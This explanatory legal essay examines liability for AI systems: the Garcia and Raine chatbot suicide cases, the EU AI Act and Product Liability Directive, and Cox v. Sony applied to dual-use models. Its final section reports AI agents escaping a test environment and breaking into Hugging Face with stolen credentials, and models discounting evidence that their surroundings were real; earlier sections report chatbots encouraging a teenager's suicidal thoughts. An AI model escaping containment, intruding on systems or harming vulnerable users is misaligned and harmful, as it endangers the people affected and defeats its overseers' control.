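In an *Order* filed on 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, a federal trial court, dismissed the claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress on Garcia but let the rest of the case proceed. She was ruling on the companies' motions to dismiss the amended complaint, so she took Garcia's allegations as true.

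Character Technologies argued that its app was a service rather than a product, a finding that would have defeated the product liability claims. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. One court rejected a claim by a mother who said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. Courts disagree about whether apps and websites are products. In 2023 a California state judge thought Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state allowed product claims about particular functions of social media platforms.

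Conway relied partly on a Florida ruling about Lyft, the taxi app. A man hit by a Lyft driver said the app had distracted the driver. The judge in that case treated the app as a product because the claim was about how it worked, not any idea it expressed. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

The judge gave as examples of design choices the missing age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. She did not say whether a poor choice of training data could be a design defect.

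Conway's distinction is easy to apply to age checks, because a judge can describe what is wrong with them without reading any messages. It is much harder to apply to human mannerisms. A chatbot seems human mostly through what it writes, so a mannerism like "Uhm" is part of the text itself. A distracting taxi app, by contrast, would distract a driver whatever its text said. Conway did not explain how a jury should separate the way a character talks from what it expresses.

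She also let the negligence claims proceed. Releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, which was enough to give them a duty of care.

### The free speech defence

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through lawsuits between private parties. Character Technologies argued that the amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive what the characters say. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, published by the American think tank AEI, quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, even when the speech allegedly led to a child's suicide.

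Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. She thought its position was similar to that of a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed in 1976 to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not sell to. But the company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters with those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, and Conway asked what made them alike. Games communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music that people have devised. Conway cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes any expressive choice when a company hands decisions to an AI. She declined, at that stage, to treat what the characters wrote as speech.

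TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had filed a brief arguing that a model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech organisation FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory. The criticism is partly fair, since she found the company's argument incomplete but didn't say what was missing. She left the question open for later in the case.

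The defence was awkward for both sides. Garcia did not need to prove intent to show a design defect, but she alleged that the company had deliberately made its characters sexual and given them human mannerisms. Proving this would make the characters' lines look more like the result of human choices, which is what Barrett's question was about. The company would find it harder to deny having chosen how the characters talked if it claimed their words as expression. Claims about age checks avoid most of this difficulty because a company can check a user's age without changing any character's lines.

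### Google as the maker of a component

Manufacturers often buy parts from other companies. In Florida, the supplier of a part is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it played a substantial role in building the part into the product and this made the product defective.

Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, an early chatbot model that Google declined to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model behind Character.AI and later supplied the computing power to run it. Conway held that Google could be a supplier if it had contributed the model itself, but not if Character.AI had only used similar technology that Google had made public. She distinguished a case involving a company that had helped design car seats for Saturn, because Google's alleged involvement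 went much further.

Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped to distribute a defective product, because Google's researchers had warned that people would read too much into such a model's text. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that at this stage she could not consider what Google might have done about those warnings.

The component theory could apply to any developer whose model another company puts into an app. A firm that only published a research paper would be safe under Conway's reasoning. A developer that released open weights would be more exposed to liability, because the weights are part of the finished product. The plaintiff would still have to show that the model was defective before the other company adapted it.

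In a claim more directly about training data, Garcia argued that Google had unjustly profited from models trained on users' conversations, including her son's. Conway held that this benefit was too indirect to support the claim, but she allowed Garcia to pursue her allegation that Google had received access to the conversations themselves.

### The settlement

On 7 January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, before any jury heard the evidence. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the settlement as "in principle". It also covered the founders, and the defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy, a CNN reporter,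 wrote that the terms were not immediately available.

No appeals court reviewed Conway's order, and it does not bind other judges. Character Technologies has since barred under-18s from open-ended chat, a change close to the first alternative on Garcia's list. American rules of evidence generally stop a claimant from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, but the claimant may use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the company disputes that.

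### The message as evidence

In *Walters* and *Starbuck*, the wrong was the false statement itself, whereas the wrong alleged in *Garcia* was in earlier design decisions, and the character's last reply was evidence of how the product behaved. This helps a claimant when the words are ambiguous. A court considering only the words "come home" might find nothing unlawful in them, because they are not literally a request that anybody die. If the court examines the design, it can ask why the app kept up a romance with a child who had spoken of suicide.

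Some of these earlier decisions are training choices, such as what data to use and which answers to reward. Others concern the product around the model, such as whether it remembers what a user said last month, whether it checks users' ages and what its filters block. A company can change these features without changing the model's weights. Much of what Garcia complained about was neither training nor output, so product liability does not divide neatly into liability for training and liability for outputs.

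The theory also makes the user's part in the conversation less important. Users can create their own characters on the app, but Garcia alleged that the company's model controlled what those characters said and sometimes did not follow the users' instructions.

### What if the fault lay in the pretraining data?

Suppose Garcia had based her claim only on the training data, in a state that requires plaintiffs to show an alternative design. She would have had to identify the harmful material, which only the company could list. She would also have had to show that the company could have filtered it out at a reasonable cost and still had a useful model, and that a model trained on the filtered data would probably not have treated her son as this one did.

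The last step is the hardest. Removing abusive material from the data might well make a model less likely to produce sexual content, but it would not necessarily stop a character from saying "please come home to me", because a model can learn that from love stories.

It is hard to prove that unfiltered training data caused a particular dangerous reply. Suppose the original model gives a dangerous reply in 8 out of every 1,000 conversations with a suicidal teenager, and a model trained on filtered data does so in 6. The unfiltered data then accounts for two of every eight dangerous replies, so the chance that it caused any particular one is about 25%. A civil court usually requires more than 50%. If an output filter would have stopped seven of the eight, the chance that a particular reply reached the teenager because there was no filter is about 88%. Real cases are less tidy. Sewell, for example,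 exchanged messages with the app for months. But a claimant with limited money would still be sensible to focus on the missing filter.

Proving the figures for the data would also be expensive, because someone would have to train a second model from scratch on the filtered data. Experts could train smaller models instead, but the company would object that smaller models behave differently.

The consumer expectations test avoids much of this. A parent can argue that nobody expects an app rated for 12-year-olds to encourage a child's suicidal thoughts, without identifying the training choice responsible. The parent must still prove that the app's behaviour caused the death. A developer that loses under this test learns that its product was too dangerous, but not whether to spend money on better data, different fine-tuning or a filter.

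Another company may have chosen the pretraining data. Garcia alleged that by October 2024 Character Technologies had stopped pretraining models and was fine-tuning open ones, such as Meta's Llama. The seller of a finished product is generally liable for its defective parts, so the company could not escape liability simply by blaming Meta. But it could not have changed Llama's pretraining data, so its only alternatives would have been to choose another model or add safeguards.

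### Raine v. OpenAI: how a model was tuned and tested

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide. On 26 August 2025, his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts and offered to write a suicide note. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents rely on the consumer expectations test.

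The parents' main criticisms concern decisions made after pretraining. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes the family's side as saying that OpenAI twice changed it to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. If so, the parents can point to the earlier version as the alternative design. OpenAI can also replace a badly tuned model quickly, as it did in April 2025 after an update made ChatGPT too flattering. The parents would still need evidence that the earlier rules would have led to different answers.

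They have a second ready-made alternative. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI uses technology to block users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI would struggle to argue that such blocking is impossible, but it could reasonably argue that the two tasks differ, since cutting off a suicidal teenager may also do harm.

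OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", ThePrint reported.

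The hundred warnings help OpenAI show that it took precautions. They also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger, and a jury might ask why the conversation continued. The evidence about his earlier history bears on causation, a problem the parents would face whichever design choice they blamed.

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate *Raine* with eleven other lawsuits against OpenAI. The families behind the petition object to ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its human mannerisms, its flattery and what they call inadequate safety testing. Adam's father opposed coordination, while OpenAI supported it. Murphy's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* paused all twelve cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a judge was assigned to handle the cases together. He did not rule on whether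 ChatGPT was defective.

### Product or service in 2026

The twelve cases are titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, but the title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes them as applying traditional theories to a new technology. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, refused to dismiss or pause a separate lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and himself after using ChatGPT. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused because the state cases would not resolve all the claims. That reason does not address whether a chatbot is a product. Conway's order remains useful to claimants mainly because she reasoned through that question, but a judge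 who considers ChatGPT a service could still reject product claims.

More judges will have to decide whether a chatbot can be a defective product. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Florida has long let bystanders sue over defective products, so a victim there need not have used ChatGPT to sue. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private claimants in one week in October.

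### Bills to settle the question

Legislators could simplify these cases by declaring AI a product. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act about two weeks after Garcia testified at a hearing they led in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. New Jersey legislators have proposed a strict liability bill, under which claimants would not have to prove carelessness.

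John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted by JURIST, argues that strict liability could make society worse off by discouraging AI systems that do more good than harm. The people a chatbot helped don't appear in a lawsuit brought by someone it hurt. This is a serious objection to making developers pay for every injury, but it has less force against a rule that requires a reasonable alternative design, because a company can defend itself by showing that the safer version would have sacrificed too much of the product's usefulness.

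## The EU's AI Act and Product Liability Directive: duties on training and compensation for damage

The EU's Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, while American judges are deciding one lawsuit at a time whether a chatbot is one. Under the directive, a software manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defect even if it took every care. The EU's duties on training are in a separate law, the AI Act, and regulators enforce them with fines.

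### What developers must publish about training

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect opt-outs from data mining. Developers must also prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers of most open-weight models under a free licence don't have to prepare those documents, but they still need the summary and the copyright policy.

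The summary follows an official template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers public and private datasets, material from websites, user data, synthetic data, and how the developer removed illegal content. Pinsent Masons adds that developers must name the websites that supplied the most data. A newspaper can look for its own site there, as Szpunar suggested in *Like Company*, but a list of websites doesn't show which articles the developer used. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) proposes a framework for judging how good the published summaries are.

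Article 53 of the AI Act covers disclosure and copyright. It doesn't require anyone to leave dangerous material out of the training data, although the developers of the most advanced models have a separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, none of which would go to an author whose book the company had copied.

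### Data quality in high-risk systems

Article 10 goes further by setting standards for the data itself. It covers high-risk systems, which include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, the training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must also check the data for gaps and for biases that could endanger health or lead to unlawful discrimination. A regulator can find a breach before the system has given anyone a harmful answer. The maximum fine is the same as for general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe.

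In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the start of these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption also covers later copies of the same design. A company with weak training data therefore has a reason to launch in time to qualify and then change the design as little as possible.

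Since 2 December 2026, the same amendments have banned companies from marketing AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system has another purpose, the ban applies only if its design, training or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble mentions data cleaning, training the model to refuse, and output filters as possible safeguards. Developers can therefore choose among these, provided the result is reliable. The choice is narrower for models with open weights, because users can leave out an output filter.

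### Compensation without proof of carelessness

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability directive from 1985. It covers software on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public can rightly expect or the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectations test in some American states. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse, including by children, and a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. The disclaimers that helped OpenAI against Walters would count for much less under the directive.

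The directive excludes information, such as the text of an e-book, but covers harm that software causes through its execution. A chatbot's answer is text that software composes for one user while running, so courts will have to decide whether to treat it as information or as part of the software's execution. Judge Conway faced a similar problem in *Garcia* when she separated an app from the ideas it expressed.

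People, but not companies, can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they use it only for work, and for the loss of data that they don't use for work.

The injured person can sue the manufacturer of the finished product and, if a defective component caused the harm, the component's manufacturer. If a hospital app contains another developer's faulty model, both companies may be liable, and the patient can recover the full amount from either. A company that sells someone else's product under its own name counts as a manufacturer. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A distributor is liable only if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the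 patient's request. A contract cannot take away these rights.

The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. Developers of open-weight models will probably argue about whether weights without the training data are open source, and whether a large company ever gives away a model for non-commercial reasons.

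### Products that change after release

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls, and a manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control. OpenAI would therefore be responsible for an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, even if the earlier version had been safe.

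According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, such as a system that keeps learning in use, remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If learning or an update substantially changes the product, it counts as a new product from that day, and the usual ten-year period for bringing claims starts again.

A company that substantially modifies another manufacturer's model outside that manufacturer's control, and puts the result on the market, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Fine-tuning could count as a substantial modification if it creates a new danger and changes the model's purpose in a way the original developer had not foreseen. The company can avoid liability by proving that the harm came from a part its changes didn't affect.

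### A deadline that some countries will miss

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to apply to products placed on the market before that date. Read literally, neither set of rules covers products placed on the market that day, though the preamble suggests that the new rules do. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules.

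The AI Act applies directly throughout the EU, but each member state has to write the Product Liability Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first national adoption around the start of 2026. In June, Jones Day listed Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania among the states that had published draft bills. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no public progress that summer in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

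A patient generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline for writing the directive into national law, its courts will have to apply the old law, interpreting it in line with the directive where the old law's wording allows. No court has yet applied the new rules to an AI system.

### A diagnostic tool that misses a melanoma

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI tool that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The company trained the tool on photographs, 98% of which show pale skin. The tool finds 95% of melanomas on pale skin but only 70% on dark skin. If the company tests it on photographs with the same mix of skin tones, it finds 94.5% of melanomas overall, which hides the lower rate on dark skin. At one hospital, the tool then classifies a dark-skinned woman's mole as harmless. A year later, doctors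 discover that the mole was a melanoma and that the cancer has spread.

Which rules apply depends on when the company first sold the tool:

| First sold in the EU | Product liability rules | AI Act's data quality rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 December 2026 | Old rules, unless substantially modified later | Only after a significant design change from 2 August 2028, or by 2 August 2030 if meant for public authorities |
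| From then until 1 August 2028 | New rules | Same as above |
| From 2 August 2028 | New rules | Yes |

The last row assumes the law stays as it is. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that legislators agreed in May 2026 to keep medical devices fully within the AI Act, contrary to a Commission proposal. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) expects the question to return when the EU revises its medical device law.

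If the data quality rules apply, a regulator can ask how the company chose the photographs, whether it looked for gaps in them and what it did about any it found. It can then fine the company or have the tool withdrawn because of problems with the photographs, even if no patient has been harmed, but it cannot use the AI Act to compensate the woman.

She has to sue and prove her injury, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. Her first difficulty is that the company has the evidence. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, for example with the tool's report and the later diagnosis, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile documents that don't yet exist, such as a breakdown of test results by skin colour. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting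 who sees them. If the company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the tool was defective.

The company's documents might also show that it breached the data quality rules in Article 10 of the AI Act. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Article 10 is very probably such a requirement, because it requires checks for biases that could affect health, though no court has confirmed this. So a breach of a training duty helps the patient win a case about an output. If Article 10 didn't yet apply to the tool, she could still argue that the public expects a mole checker to work on dark skin.

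Causation is harder to prove. This tool misses 30 of every 100 melanomas on dark skin. If experts agree that a properly trained tool would have missed only 7, it would have caught about 23 of those 30, so the chance that the defect caused her missed diagnosis is about 77%. National courts often require a high degree of probability, and 77% may not be enough. But if technical or scientific complexity would make proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. She would not have to explain how the model works. She would also need evidence that earlier treatment would have spared her some of the harm.

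The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the photograph was too blurred for any tool to read. It could also try to prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, even if the company didn't have it. Here the defence should fail, because testing the tool separately on dark skin would have revealed the defect. It may work better for a general-purpose model with a dangerous behaviour that nobody yet knows how to look for. Member states may exclude this defence in some cases, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that their draft laws already differ on it.

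A doctor's careless reliance on the tool would not reduce the compensation the company owes the injured patient. Proof that the training data met every legal standard would not reduce it either, unless complying with the law made the tool defective.

### Losses that fall outside the directive

Strict liability under the directive does not cover purely economic loss (money lost without injury or damage to property). ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not change that. Privacy violations and discrimination are also not grounds for a claim by themselves, and harm to reputation is not on the directive's list of damage, so Walters, Starbuck and Wolf River would all have had to rely on other law.

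The directive also may not cover harm that a model does during a developer's own tests, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate about responsibility for such harm.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of the gap. It covered fault-based claims and could have applied to any loss that national law compensates. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. Training a high-risk system on data that failed the AI Act's quality rules was one such breach. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so someone who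 loses money or a job because of a badly trained system must still prove under ordinary national law that the breach caused the output.

Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to try again to pass AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that the centrist parties that support the Commission's president are themselves split. A Green member who wants new rules compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, saying nobody would call such a charger innovative.

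## Cox v. Sony and the law of dual-use tools, applied to dangerous capabilities

Some tools do harm only because of how people choose to use them, unlike a phone charger that explodes in normal use. Makers of such tools usually argue that the user alone should be liable. The US Supreme Court has considered that defence in three copyright cases, about a video recorder, file-sharing software and internet access. The claim in each was contributory infringement, which means helping somebody else to infringe copyright.

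### From the Betamax to Cox

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because viewers were using it to copy films from television. On 17 January 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four. Most owners recorded programmes to watch them later, which the majority considered fair use. Because the machine was capable of substantial lawful uses, Sony could sell it without being liable for buyers who infringed. The majority also noted that Sony's contact with those buyers ended when it sold them the machine.

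On 27 June 2005, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Grokster and StreamCast, two companies whose free software let people swap files directly between their computers. The Court held that anyone who distributes a tool in order to promote infringement is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the tool also has lawful uses. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had lost in court, and they earned more from advertising the more people swapped. Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, which supported the finding of intent, but the Court added that a missing filter would not be enough by itself.

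In *Cox v. Sony*, Sony's music company and other record labels sued Cox, an American internet provider, over songs that its customers had pirated in 2013 and 2014. In those two years Cox received more than 160,000 notices tracing piracy to its customers' connections. It cut off 32 customers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. In 2019 a jury awarded the labels $1 billion, or about $100,000 for each of some 10,000 works. An appeals court later ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement.

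On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that finding. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A copyright owner can show this intent only by proving that the provider encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither, although it knew that some customers would infringe.

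Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's narrow rule. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), Sotomayor would have kept other routes to liability open. For decades, lower courts had held companies liable for contributing materially to infringement they knew about. Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected that test. Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* criticizes Thomas's discussion for citing no lower court decision except the one under review.

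The Court sent the case back for further proceedings, but its reading of copyright law now binds every American court. The new rule is easy to apply, but it also gives a company no reason, under this part of the law, to read the warnings it receives, even if there are 160,000 of them.

### When ChatGPT's users get articles from the *New York Times*

The *New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI in the federal trial court in Manhattan in December 2023. Its complaint included examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of *Times* articles. The *Times* mainly claims that the companies themselves infringe. It also claims that, if the court decides that users make the infringing copies, the companies contributed to the users' infringement.

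In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the contributory claim because he found it plausible that the companies knew, or had reason to know, that users were infringing. A year later, *Cox* made such knowledge insufficient. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, the decision is likely to make it generally harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement. The *Times* would now need evidence that OpenAI encouraged people to extract articles or tailored ChatGPT to that purpose. Such evidence will be hard to find, since people use ChatGPT for many lawful purposes and OpenAI says it tries to prevent recitation. The case was still pending in November 2026.

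Vicarious liability is one of two remaining routes. It covers a company that can supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement, even if the company did not intend it. The Supreme Court did not rule on vicarious liability in *Cox*. The appeals court had already rejected it because customers paid Cox the same monthly fee whether or not they pirated music. OpenAI supervises its users far more closely than Cox did, but it also charges most subscribers a flat fee, so the *Times* would have to show that free access to its articles helps attract subscribers.

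A court could instead treat OpenAI as the one that made the copy, as the Munich court did in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, but an American precedent makes this harder. Cablevision, a cable company, let customers record television programmes on its servers. In 2008 the federal appeals court for New York held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. OpenAI can argue that typing a prompt is like pressing that button. However, Cablevision's customers selected particular programmes, whereas a ChatGPT user can ask a general question and receive a paragraph from the *Times* without having asked for it. The appeals court also stressed that Cablevision did not control what the channels broadcast, but OpenAI chose its training data.

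### How far a chatbot resembles a video recorder

Microsoft itself made this comparison in 2024 when it asked Stein to dismiss parts of the case, arguing that copyright law should not obstruct language models any more than it had obstructed the video recorder. Hollywood had predicted that the recorder would ruin it, but went on to earn a great deal from selling films on tape. The comparison is therefore a fair warning against banning a technology because some people misuse it.

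The Betamax comparison is less accurate about who did what. A new Betamax contained no films, and the viewer decided what to record, whereas a model already contains whatever it memorised in training. A fairer comparison would be a recorder sold with parts of several thousand films already inside and no list of which ones. Sony also could not see what its customers recorded, but a company that hosts a chatbot receives every prompt, produces every answer and can refuse any request.

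| Tool | Did the maker supply the works? | Could it stop a particular use? | Liable for users' infringement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betamax | No | No | No |
| Grokster's software | No | No | Yes, for encouraging it |
| Cox's internet service | No | Only by cutting off the customer | No |
| Hosted chatbot | Some, through memorisation | Yes | Undecided |
| Open-weight model | Some, through memorisation | Not after release | Undecided |

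After *Cox*, control over use matters less than it might seem. Cox won even though it had a continuing relationship with its customers and could have disconnected them. It could not block a single song, as a chatbot's deployer can block a single answer, but Thomas's rule depends on intent, not on how precise the controls are. If control mattered more, a developer could reduce its exposure to liability by releasing the model's weights and giving up the ability to refuse requests.

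The better reason to reject the comparison is what the developer put into the model. Neither Sony nor Cox had itself copied the works its customers copied, but a developer has. A court can therefore examine the developer's own conduct without asking whether it meant to help anyone.

Training choices can matter even under the narrow rule. A start-up that fine-tuned a model on one novelist's books and advertised it as a way to read them for free would have both encouraged infringement and built a product tailored to it. Meta trained Llama not to recite books, which would help it deny that it intended infringement.

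### The same skill for the engineer and the thief

Finding security flaws in software is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A bank checking its own software and someone planning to rob the bank would make the same request. If the Betamax rule applied to hacking, a developer would almost always escape liability for its users' crimes, because defending computers is plainly a substantial lawful use.

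The rule does not apply directly, because it is a rule of copyright law. But the Supreme Court has also been cautious about holding the makers of other dangerous tools liable. In June 2025 it unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gun manufacturers, including Smith & Wesson, over weapons that reached drug cartels. Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided illegal sales, which requires more than knowing that some dealers made them. A federal statute also shields gun manufacturers from most such suits, but AI developers have no equivalent. If a criminal uses a model to help attack a company's computers, the company could therefore still try to prove that the developer was negligent.

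That would compensate the company only after the attack, and perhaps not fully. A hospital whose systems go down may suffer harm that no payment can undo. Governments have therefore begun to restrict some capabilities before anyone has misused them.

### Restricting a model before it does harm

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu of California attributes the restriction to the models' advanced hacking capabilities. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the government's approach as licensing in practice, although an executive order issued the same month disclaims any licensing requirement.

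A government department made this decision, and no court had to find that anyone had been harmed. The department could act on what the models were able to do, without tracing a capability to particular training data. The decision burdened every customer, including those using the models to repair their own software, and gave developers little guidance on how much hacking skill would be too much in their next model.

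The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI model designed to generate images of child sexual abuse. The offence would carry up to five years in prison and would not cover general-purpose models. The images are already illegal, but the new offence would apply even if nobody had used the model to produce one. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025, and the House of Lords was still examining it at the end of that year.

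The British offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the model for, much as liability in *Cox* can depend on whether a company tailored its service to infringement. A person who fine-tunes an ordinary image generator on abuse material would commit the offence, but the original developer would not be guilty merely because its model could be adapted that way. This test works for abuse images because a model specialised in making them has no legitimate use. But a model specialised in finding software flaws has many legitimate uses, so a similar law against hacking tools would either miss most dangerous models or criminalise security companies.

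### Break-ins during testing

Neither the Betamax rule nor ordinary product liability was designed for harm that AI models cause before their developer releases them. Such harm occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, in what it believed was an isolated test environment. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

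The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to California's later complaint. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days afterwards. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, adds that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems, and the state says some of the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

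Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on this error, but it also judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, which is a fault in how they had learned to behave.

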